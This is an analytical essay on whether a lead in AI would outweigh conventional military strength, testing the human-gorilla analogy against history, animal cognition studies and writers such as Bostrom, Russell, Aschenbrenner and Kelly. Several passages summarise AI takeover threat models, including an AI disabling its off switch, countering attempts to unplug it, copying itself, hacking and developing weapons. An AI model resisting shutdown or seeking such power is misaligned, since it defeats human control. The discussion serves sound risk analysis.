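# Whether dominance in AI would make conventional military advantages matter less, and the analogy with human intelligence and other species

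## What does the claim say?

Governments usually judge a country's military strength by its ships, aircraft, armour and troops, and by the fuel, ammunition and factories that support them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a large enough lead in AI would make these matter much less. In their view, a country with far better AI than its rivals would not need to match their navies and air forces, because it could invent weapons and break into enemy systems faster than the rivals could respond.

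According to the claim, a lead in AI could outweigh a rival's advantage in conventional forces. For example, a country with 100 warships and 500 combat aircraft would normally start a war at a large disadvantage against a rival with 300 warships and 1,500 aircraft of about the same quality. If the claim is right, the first country could overcome that disadvantage with AI systems that do the work of millions of excellent engineers, analysts and hackers, provided the rival had nothing like them.

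Supporters often cite other species, such as gorillas, which are stronger than humans but survive only if humans let them. The economist Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls this the "gorilla problem" and uses the term for the fear that AI could marginalize humanity as a whole. A contest between two countries is different because both sides are human and one merely has better machines. For example, an AI that escaped everyone's control might overpower humanity and leave the country that built it no better off than its enemies. A very powerful AI that obeyed its owner might still give that owner little advantage over a rival whose AI was nearly as good.

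### The terms

Conventional forces are non-nuclear armed forces and the supplies that keep them fighting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle the technology, defines superintelligence in almost the same way.

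The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for war, though some military writers treat them as one thing. AGI would give a country a huge supply of cheap skilled labour, and a rival with enough money could hire people to do some of the same work. That wouldn't be possible with superintelligence, because no person would be good enough to do its work.

AI dominance is a lead in AI so large that no rival can match the leader's systems or the work they do. Unlike superintelligence, which is a property of a machine, dominance depends on how one country's AI compares with that of others. If two hostile countries had superintelligence of about the same quality, neither would have AI dominance. A country could also dominate with systems well short of superintelligence if everyone else's were much worse.

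The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced another term, decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology and other things, sufficient for complete world domination. A country that sinks its neighbour's fleet may have won a war, and perhaps control of a region, but it is still far from having this kind of advantage. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale tried to make the term easier to test. By this definition, an actor has the advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom had treated willingness as separate from ability. If willingness is included, a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity might count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. For questions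 about fleets, Bostrom's focus on ability seems better, since defence planners have to prepare for what a rival could do as well as for what it seems likely to do.

### Three versions of the claim

People make the claim at three different strengths, and an argument that supports one can easily pass for an argument for another.

On the weak version of the claim, AI improves existing forces. Missiles hit more often, mechanics find faults sooner, and commanders understand the battle better. Like radar and satellite navigation, AI makes ships and aircraft more useful, so it gives countries no reason to build fewer of them.

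In the middle version of the claim, a large lead in AI can outweigh a large lead in ships and aircraft. A country with 100 warships and far better AI could defeat a country with 300, or deter it from fighting. The number of ships still matters, and a small lead in AI might not make up for a large shortage. Nuclear weapons also still matter, because a country that has lost its fleet can still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

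The strong version has neither of those limits. On this view, possessing superintelligence would make conventional forces nearly irrelevant, even against a nuclear power. Whoever had it could force a rival with the world's largest navy and a thousand nuclear warheads to obey.

### Who has held which version

The best-known statement on the subject is Vladimir Putin's, made to schoolchildren in September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Quoted alone, it sounds like the strong version, but the rest of the talk was milder, as Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to monopolize AI and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it took the lead. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side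 with the better drones would win. That prediction, in which one fleet of machines still beats another, is closer to the middle version.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the strong version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies such as stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." In his view, a lead of one to three years could be worth as much as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months might suffice. He thinks it likely that the leader could even destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them. He acknowledges that nobody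 knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

However, Aschenbrenner expects the leader to have an advantage in numbers too, because robot factories would soon give it millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In his account, the ships, tanks and aircraft that countries own today would become irrelevant. This is much less strange than the idea that a clever enough country could do without weapons, and it makes his argument depend heavily on how quickly factories can grow.

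Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more careful to separate the middle and strong versions. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta. They call the middle version "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. They call the strong version a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. They say AI may make both possible but don't forecast either, and they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. They also accept the weak version, and advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

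They compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors among the Aztecs. Like Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War, this comparison involves humans against humans. Such examples are more directly relevant to a contest between states than the comparison with gorillas, although historians can also dispute them in more detail.

Statements from 2026 are often grander and less exact. In January, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*). This warning is about the size of the danger, so a reader could accept it along with any of the three versions of the claim, or think that the danger comes from the AI itself. Similarly, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a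 race for "global dominance" in AI, as pimpale notes, but a government can want to win that race for economic reasons alone.

Ben Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at US Space Command and writes in a personal capacity, addresses the military question more directly. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI, a term he also uses for superintelligence. In his scenario, an American system takes control of the country's defences in May 2030. A Chinese system classifies this as a threat and responds within twelve hours. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won. So conventional forces could become useless without anyone gaining from it. The strong version of the claim also requires the owner of the AI to win.

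According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND advises the United States to invest now in keeping its options open, because nobody knows what the path to superintelligence will look like. The advice includes overhauling existing security institutions so that they can use AI. This overhaul is sensible under the weak version of the claim and does no harm under the other two.

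### AI in late 2026, and a word with two meanings

Nobody has yet tested the strong version of the claim, because it concerns machines that are still hypothetical, though they may exist soon. AI is already speeding up research, including AI research, and Croxton reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has argued that AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if the trend of the past decade continues, though he isn't certain it will.

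Hacking is the ability with the most direct military use. Bilge (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating on OpenAI's own scale. This is weaker than saying it had found such capabilities, but it suggests that existing systems are close to the first step of the argument, in which better AI gives some kind of power over others.

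The word "superintelligence" has also acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order uses the definition of AI already in US law, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans set. A spam filter would seem to qualify, since it predicts which emails are spam. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

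Not everyone has accepted the new term. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old one. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. Giella found that federal departments use both terms, sometimes on the same page. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate.

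The two meanings make defence news harder to interpret. If an official announces that American forces now use Super Intelligence, the statement may be true under the order's definition but false in the older sense, and it would support only the weak version of the claim. The middle and strong versions depend on AI far beyond what rivals have, and the strong version also requires superintelligence in the older sense.

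### The links in the argument

To get from a better AI to the strong version, five things have to be true.

1. Intelligence yields power. Being better at cognitive tasks has to bring control over what happens in the world, and more intelligence has to keep bringing more of it. The gorilla analogy supports this link most directly.

2. The power takes military form. A design for a better torpedo sinks nothing. Someone has to test it, build it in quantity and teach crews to use it. Critics doubt this link in particular, pimpale notes, because a new weapon may need energy, physical experiments and time that no amount of thought can replace.

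3. It beats numbers. The new weapons and plans have to be good enough, and to arrive soon enough, to defeat an enemy who has more of everything else.

4. It gets past nuclear weapons. A losing country with a surviving arsenal can still answer with a nuclear attack, so the leader has to destroy that arsenal, block it, or make its owner unable to give the order.

5. The owner keeps it. Rivals may steal the AI, copy it or build their own, and the AI may stop obeying. The lead has to last long enough for its owner to use it.

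The weak version needs only the first two links, and not much from either. The middle version needs the first three, and needs the fifth to hold for the length of a war or a crisis. Only the strong version needs all five, and it is easy to underestimate how much each extra link lowers the probability. Someone who gave every link an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the links already counted held, would give the middle version about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) and the strong one 33 per cent (0.8⁵). With 95 per cent for every link, the strong version would get 77 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the results can be too low as well as too high, since a leader in AI might find a way around a link. For example, a country whose AI made it rich enough to build 400 warships would not need the third link.

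## What does the gorilla analogy argue?

The gorilla analogy is the main support for the first of these links. It began as a warning about humanity as a whole, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a war between two countries.

### Where the analogy comes from

*The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes an early version of the argument by comparing our ancestors with other animals in general rather than with gorillas. It describes life on Earth five million years ago as an arms race that no species was winning. Some animals had teeth and claws, others had shells, horns or venom, and every new weapon eventually met a new defence. Our ancestors, whom Yudkowsky calls "Squishy Things", had none of these, yet their descendants built nuclear bombs. He was writing against people who thought that an AI without a robot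 body could do nothing interesting. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replied that guns are themselves a product of intelligence.

This reply holds for humans as a species, but not for one person in a fight. Human intelligence produced guns over a very long time, but an unarmed genius facing an armed robber cannot invent one before the robber fires. Similarly, a country that relied on AI instead of warships might or might not be able to develop the weapons it needed, depending on how much time it had before the war.

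Nick Bostrom made the gorilla analogy in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he wrote, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In the same way, humanity's fate would come to depend on what a superintelligent machine did. Bostrom is fairly cautious in this passage, which the Oxford Martin School's page on the book reproduces, and writes that such a machine "could" become very powerful. He also says humans have an advantage that gorillas never had, because they get to make the first move.

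Bostrom repeated the argument on American public radio in January 2015, in an interview titled *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (KVPR, 2015). The host asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Bostrom answered that a machine as smart as a human could anticipate this and take countermeasures, and that it was already unclear where the internet's off switch was. He concluded that people would have to get superintelligence right on the first try.

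In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017), a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the name "the gorilla problem" to the creation of something more intelligent than one's own species. He said the ancestors of gorillas did this a few million years ago, and he imagined today's gorillas meeting to discuss whether it had been a good idea and concluding that it was a terrible one. In a passage of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the AI researcher Scott Emmons quotes, Russell defined the problem as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence.

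Russell used the gorilla analogy to raise a worry, then tried to justify it with a separate argument about badly chosen objectives. He said in the talk that the queasy feeling the analogy produces suggests only one remedy, to stop working on AI, and he went on to look for a more specific problem. In his example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off.

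Another version uses chimpanzees and tries to rule out two other possible explanations for human dominance, that humans vastly outnumber chimpanzees and that the world's chimpanzees have never acted together. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, humans would still win if all the chimpanzees banded together, and even if there were as many chimpanzees as people. That is surely true of humans today, but they have rifles, aircraft and everything else that earlier humans invented, so the example can't show how much of the victory would come from greater intelligence and how much from inherited technology.

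People still make the comparison. Elon Musk said in an interview broadcast in October 2026 that future AI would look at humans as humans look at chimpanzees, according to *马斯克称未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩 智慧差距引发思考* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. A few weeks later, Cocke (2026) wrote in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* that gorillas would stand no chance against our superior intelligence and our ability to coordinate. Including coordination adds a lot to the argument, because a group can coordinate well without being especially clever, as ants do.

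### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their future depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do.

2. Humans have this power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent.

3. Intelligence would do the same for any party that was smarter than another by a similar margin.

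4. A superintelligent AI would be smarter than humans by a similar margin, or a larger one.

5. So humanity's future would depend more on what the AI did than on what humans did, even if humans were physically stronger to begin with.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and it is enough by itself to show, with gorillas as the counterexample, that the stronger party does not always stay in control. This matters because people who count warships can easily assume that the side with more of them must be safe.

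However, one example can't show how often something happens, so the argument depends on its other premises for that. The second is a claim about prehistory that researchers dispute. The third is the most open to challenge because it generalises from a single case. If that generalisation held, more intelligent animals would usually dominate less intelligent ones, but they don't. Leopards, for example, kill chimpanzees. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, who admits to being no expert, suggests that humans differ from other animals in kind, and that animals on the smarter side of some divide beat those on the other side. The commenter considers it an open question whether a similar divide separates humans from future AI, and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that one does.

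That seems about right, and it affects both the third and fourth premises. If there is a divide, the size of the gap in intelligence matters less than whether the AI crosses it. If there isn't, a somewhat smarter AI might be only somewhat more powerful, as a chimpanzee is compared with a monkey.

The analogy's conclusion is also weaker than people often assume. Gorillas have lost control over their future, but they still exist, and an AI with the same power over humans might use it well, badly or hardly at all. In a contest between countries, though, losing control would be enough for defeat, because a government that survived only because its rival allowed it to would have lost even without any fighting.

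### What the analogy leaves out

The short version of the gorilla analogy doesn't explain how the more intelligent party wins, so people who use it often add an explanation. AISafety.info lists several things a superintelligent AI could do in a takeover: build up wealth, persuade or pay people to help it, break into computers, copy itself onto other machines, and develop new weapons, including engineered diseases. Each item needs its own evidence, which the analogy doesn't provide. Humans' power over gorillas, for example, is not evidence that an AI could gain power by hacking. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies seriously but argues that seizing military power would be much harder than many people suggest.

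The analogy also doesn't specify how quickly greater intelligence leads to dominance. Humans' rise was slow, and for most of it their intelligence would have had no noticeable effect on gorillas. The first chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a fuller account, in which fairly small changes to the brain let our ancestors think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and build up knowledge over generations. Farming then supported larger and denser populations, whose members could specialize and exchange ideas. A few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to increase its production enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes about ninety minutes.

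Supporters can answer that AI will not have to wait for evolution or farming, and that it starts with everything humans have written down. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about computers rather than on the analogy. Someone who accepted the whole analogy could still think the change would take a week or a century, and that difference would matter for naval planning.

Nobody knows how large a gap in intelligence would be needed, either. The gap between humans and gorillas is large enough, but there is no unit for measuring it, so nobody can tell whether the gap between humans and an AI slightly better than the best scientists would be a tenth as large or ten times as large. The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that humans would be in a position like an animal's at all. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable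 of any abstract understanding. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, so they could understand a good deal even about minds more capable than their own.

Vinding's point weakens the comparison, since a gorilla doesn't know that it is in a contest. But understanding what an opponent is trying to do is often not enough to win, as when an amateur plays chess against a grandmaster.

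### From species to states

The fourth premise changes most when the analogy moves from AI against humanity to one state against another. The leading country's people are no cleverer than its rival's, so its people and machines together would have to surpass the rival's people and machines by something like the margin between humans and gorillas. A rival with no AI might be that far behind, but one with last year's AI might not be, and even Aschenbrenner warns that China isn't out of the race.

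Suppose one gorilla troop had a few hundred armed humans who did whatever it asked. It could easily defeat the troop in the next valley, however many large males that troop had. But if the second troop also had armed humans, with slightly older rifles, the result would be much harder to predict, and numbers would matter again.

The rival also knows what is coming. A government can study another country's AI programme, copy its tools or attack it while it is still weak, and it can start as soon as it reads the public books and speeches about AI. Gorillas' ancestors could do none of this to early humans. Campanella makes a related point in the article that introduced the "gorilla problem" earlier, also printed in the Taipei Times (2024). He notes that humans would be making their cleverer successor on purpose, whereas apes gave rise to humans by pure chance. The weaker state may also have nuclear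 weapons that can threaten cities, and gorillas have never been able to threaten humans on that scale.

Humans and gorillas have been diverging for about ten million years, by Russell's figure, whereas one country's AI may be only months ahead of another's. How much a lead of months matters depends on how fast things are changing. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. At that rate, a country six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would have an economy about 6 per cent larger (2^(0.5/6.3) ≈ 1.06). If the growth rate jumped again by as much as it did with farming and industry, the economy would double about every two weeks. Six months would then contain 13 doublings, so a country that made the jump six months before its rival could grow more than 8,000-fold in that time (2¹³ = 8,192).

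Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this extrapolation, and neither should a defence ministry, since factories, mines and power stations may not be able to grow nearly that fast. But the arithmetic shows why the two sides misunderstand each other. A gap of a few months seems small to people who expect AI to speed up ordinary progress, but very long to those who expect an explosion.

The argument is in one respect stronger when applied to states. An escaped AI would start with no territory, troops or factories, and would have to acquire or borrow them while hiding from the people who wanted to switch it off. A government already has these things, and if it owned a superintelligent AI, it could give the AI a laboratory and a defence budget.

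The bigger difficulty is that the builders in the original story are gorillas too. The gorillas at Russell's regretful meeting are descended from the ones that made the cleverer species, and they have no more say over their future than any other ape. A country that built a superintelligence would be in their position. The analogy favours that country over its rivals only if we assume that the machine obeys its owner, and nothing in the history of humans and gorillas supports that assumption. In a podcast interview, Russell told Woodson (2020) that nobody had yet offered even a plausible story about how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever. Whether engineers can do so is a separate question, but a troop that can't control its armed humans is in more danger from them than the neighbouring troop is.

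Popular writing often assumes that whoever invents a superintelligent AI would control it. The South China Morning Post column *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* expects such an AI to view the smartest humans as we view apes. It also suggests that the AI could help its inventor rule the world, partly by disabling an opponent's military superiority. The column adds that this is frightening for anyone who doesn't trust the machine. But if the inventor stood to the machine as an ape stands to a human, trust would make little difference, because the inventor would not be the one in control.

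The RAND strategy has a separate goal for each of the two problems. Clark quotes its purpose as securing American geopolitical advantage and ensuring "humanity's survival with agency". A government could achieve either goal and fail at the other.

### Is "smarter" a single quantity?

Every premise after the first depends on ranking minds as more or less intelligent, and Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks nobody can do this. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus and a parrot, and says science has no evidence for any such order. He criticizes Bostrom in particular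 for drawing intelligence as a line with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other.

People who study animals tend to work the way Kelly recommends. They break intelligence down into measurable abilities, as ThePrint reports, and haven't settled whether cats or dogs are more intelligent.

Russell gives two replies to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). The first is that a machine could exceed humans in every ability that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. The second is that Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to do this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort to the chimpanzee", which survives only because humans allow it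 to.

Russell has the stronger argument, at least on safety. Kelly shows that there may be no overall ranking of minds, but one side can still lose everything to an opponent that it beats at some tasks. The definition of superintelligence also works without such a ranking, because a judge can compare a machine with the best humans one task at a time. Kelly's prediction that a general-purpose mind would do many things but "none of them very well" looks weaker than it did in 2017, now that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude do expert work in many fields.

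But if humans rule chimpanzees despite having worse short-term memory, then some abilities bring power and others don't, and the analogy doesn't show which are which. David Leslie, reviewing *Human Compatible*, complained that Russell's account of intelligence was "dizzyingly inconsistent". AISafety.info avoids the problem by counting as intelligence any traits that go into making effective decisions. That makes it almost true by definition that intelligence brings power, but it leaves open whether a machine that proves theorems and writes excellent software is intelligent in this broad sense.

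The essayist Mike Brock makes a similar complaint in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). Brock writes that the gorilla gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which capacities would put humans in that position. Brock argues that establishing this requires saying what the machine can accomplish and how those accomplishments become power over people who may oppose it. In Brock's account, speakers instead move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", and the discussion soon turns to extinction.

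Brock points out that serious definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Bostrom has used it to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end. A machine could do well by one definition and poorly by the other. For example, an AI trained on every recorded submarine hunt might be very good at finding familiar submarines, and so very useful to an admiral, but slow to adapt when the enemy introduced a quieter type.

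The objection is fair to the version of the analogy given on podcasts and in speeches. It is less fair to Bostrom's book, which describes how human abilities led to technology and a larger population, or to AISafety.info, which lists the means an AI might use. It also applies less to states than to escaped machines. An AI that serves a government doesn't need to choose its own future, because the government sets its aim, and it doesn't need inner experiences any more than a missile does. Brock's challenge about capacities still stands, and defence planners should insist on it. A claim that their AI can find a rival's submarines would be testable and much more useful to them than a claim that it is smarter than the rival's AI.

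### Can one predict the win without the moves?

Defenders of the analogy answer these demands for detail by arguing that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. It is safe to predict that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur at chess, even though nobody can predict which moves he will use. As AISafety.info explains, anyone who could would play as well as he does. Russell similarly argues that people can no more "just" switch off a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go at champion level, by "just" putting stones on the right squares.

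The gorilla analogy is a convincing reply to someone who says "you can't tell me how it would win, so it wouldn't". Failing to think of a winning move is weak evidence that there isn't one, particularly when the person trying to think of it is the weaker player.

However, the analogy doesn't show that a winning move exists. AISafety.info itself states one condition, that the space of possible strategies must be large and complex. In noughts and crosses, the best player can only draw against a careful child. War as a whole is more like chess, but parts of it can be very simple. A garrison that has run out of food, ammunition and ways to escape has few options, however brilliant its commander.

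Chess also has fixed rules, and it isn't obvious which side they favour. Russell remarked in the 2020 interview that chess programs don't try to bribe the referee or hypnotize the opponent because they aren't smart enough. A cleverer machine in the real world might try such moves, so an amateur would have even more to fear from it than from Carlsen. But the weaker side can break the rules too, by refusing to play, getting help from others, or attacking the data centre that runs its opponent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that games such as Go mislead people about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning, while real power comes more from the authority and trust that get many people to work together.

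People trust Carlsen to beat an amateur because he has played many public games against opponents of known strength. No superintelligence has fought a war, so a prediction that it would win rests on the general idea that better thinking produces better results. That idea is probably true, but it provides no estimate of how likely a win would be.

The most important difference between chess and a contest between states is that chess players start with equal material. Each has sixteen pieces, so the better player's skill decides the game. The claim about AI and conventional forces concerns unequal material, where the more intelligent side has 100 warships and the other has 300. To learn about that case from chess, one would have to remove some of Carlsen's pieces before the game and see how many he could play without and still win.

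## Did intelligence give humans their power over other species?

The analogy's second premise is the historical claim that humans have power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent. The power is easy to see. Conservationists estimated in 2018 that about 316,000 western lowland gorillas remained in central Africa, and the number was falling. The other kinds are much rarer, with roughly 6,800 Grauer's gorillas, a little over 1,000 mountain gorillas and fewer than 300 Cross River gorillas. Hunters shoot gorillas for meat, and loggers, miners and farmers clear the forests they live in. Ebola has killed thousands more. Mountain gorillas are the only kind whose numbers have been rising, mainly because rangers guard them and vets treat the sick ones.

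Most people who endanger gorillas do so because they want food, timber or farmland, not because they are hostile to gorillas. Humans' ability to endanger gorillas is harder to explain, because humans lacked it for most of their history.

### A late rise to power

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. The earliest known skulls held brains of roughly modern size, though the rounded shape of today's brains developed later, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, the first cities appeared about 5,500 years ago, and Chinese soldiers carried simple guns by the thirteenth century. So humans have farmed for about 4 per cent of their time on Earth and have had guns for about a quarter of one per cent, and for most of the rest they had at best a spear against an animal such as a gorilla.

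In *Better without AI*, the former AI researcher David Chapman uses this timeline against AI risk arguments. Like Brock, Chapman complains that writers on the subject rarely examine which powers superintelligence would bring, or how. They usually point to humans and chimpanzees, but Chapman replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that changed this began to build up only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. The great increase in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from better brains either.

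The point about the industrial revolution is hard to rebut. Europeans in 1900 had steamships and machine guns that Europeans in 1700 lacked, and nobody thinks their brains had improved much. But Chapman goes too far in equating early humans with chimpanzees. Long before farming, people had crossed open sea to Australia, settled in the Arctic and reached the Americas, while chimpanzees never left the forests and savannas of Africa.

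Early humans may also have wiped out many of the world's largest animals. Over roughly the past 50,000 years, Australia lost nearly 90 per cent of its large mammal genera, South America about 80 per cent and North America about 70 per cent. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors all along, lost only about 20 per cent.

Researchers still dispute what caused these extinctions. Those who blame hunters point out that the losses tended to follow people's arrival, and that the same animals had survived many earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. They also cite islands such as New Zealand, where the moa, giant flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival, with no great change in climate to explain it. Those who blame the climate reply that people spread through the Americas at about the time the last ice age was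 ending, so the two causes are hard to separate there. Archaeologists have found few sites where humans clearly killed these animals, and the Australian dates are uncertain. Many researchers now think humans were a large part of the cause, often in combination with climate.

If that is right, people with spears and fire could do something no other predator had done. This supports the analogy, since they had no writing, metal or cities. But they relied on knowledge as well as intelligence. They knew how to make spears, sew warm clothing and drive herds into traps, and nobody works all of that out in one lifetime.

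Humans also had rivals whose brains were about as large as their own. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (2024), Patel says that perhaps half a dozen human species, including Neanderthals, existed 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. One group of 1,000 to 10,000 people then became the main ancestors of everyone in Europe and Asia. Patel says the geneticist David Reich suspects a cultural change was responsible, because groups with no way of accumulating knowledge would lose much of it whenever important elders died. Patel, who calls his reading on the subject amateur, isn't satisfied with this explanation, because language is hundreds of thousands of years old and could have preserved knowledge much earlier.

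The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that the species most like us disappeared while chimpanzees survived. Neanderthals were much closer to us than gorillas are, and they are extinct. So the gap in intelligence between humans and another species is a poor predictor of how much that species suffered.

### Comparing individual minds

If humans owe their position to greater individual intelligence, a human without much education should still outperform an ape on most kinds of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but had no schooling. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, where they had human care, company and plenty of space.

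Every participant did the same 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Six concerned other minds, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had just demonstrated. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
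|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical problems overall, and much worse at using a stick. They did better on social problems, with by far the largest gap in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which children then use to learn everything else. They found no support for the rival theory that humans simply have more general intelligence, because it predicts an equal lead on both kinds of task.

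The researchers acknowledge several of the experiment's limits. Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, although earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that a human partner made much difference. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so the special human ability might be a broader ability to reason about invisible causes, including other people's thoughts.

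For the gorilla analogy, the children's age matters more. The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, matched toddlers who would go on to improve a great deal. The authors attribute most of that improvement to culture, but the experiment can't show how much would have happened without it.

Studies of memory suggest that adult humans do have greater mental capacity than chimpanzees. Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly, however, relied on the belief that chimpanzees beat humans at remembering digits, which comes from a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. They compared three pairs of mother and infant chimpanzees with nine university students, as Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reported. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The best performer, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, touched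 the squares in the right numerical order about 79 per cent of the time, far more often than any of the students.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students hadn't practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a correction to his 2012 blog post, adds that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson later trained two students who beat the chimpanzee.

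In a wider review, *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind at once, give or take one, while an adult human can hold about seven, give or take two. That would put an adult chimpanzee level with a child of four or five. However, The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

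Russell's example was therefore a bad one, but the argument it illustrated survives, because apes still outperform young children at some tasks and do not benefit from it. Overall, the evidence supports a real gap between individual humans and apes, particularly among adults. But this gap probably cannot explain how humans came to build nuclear submarines, since no individual human could build one.

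### Knowledge that builds up

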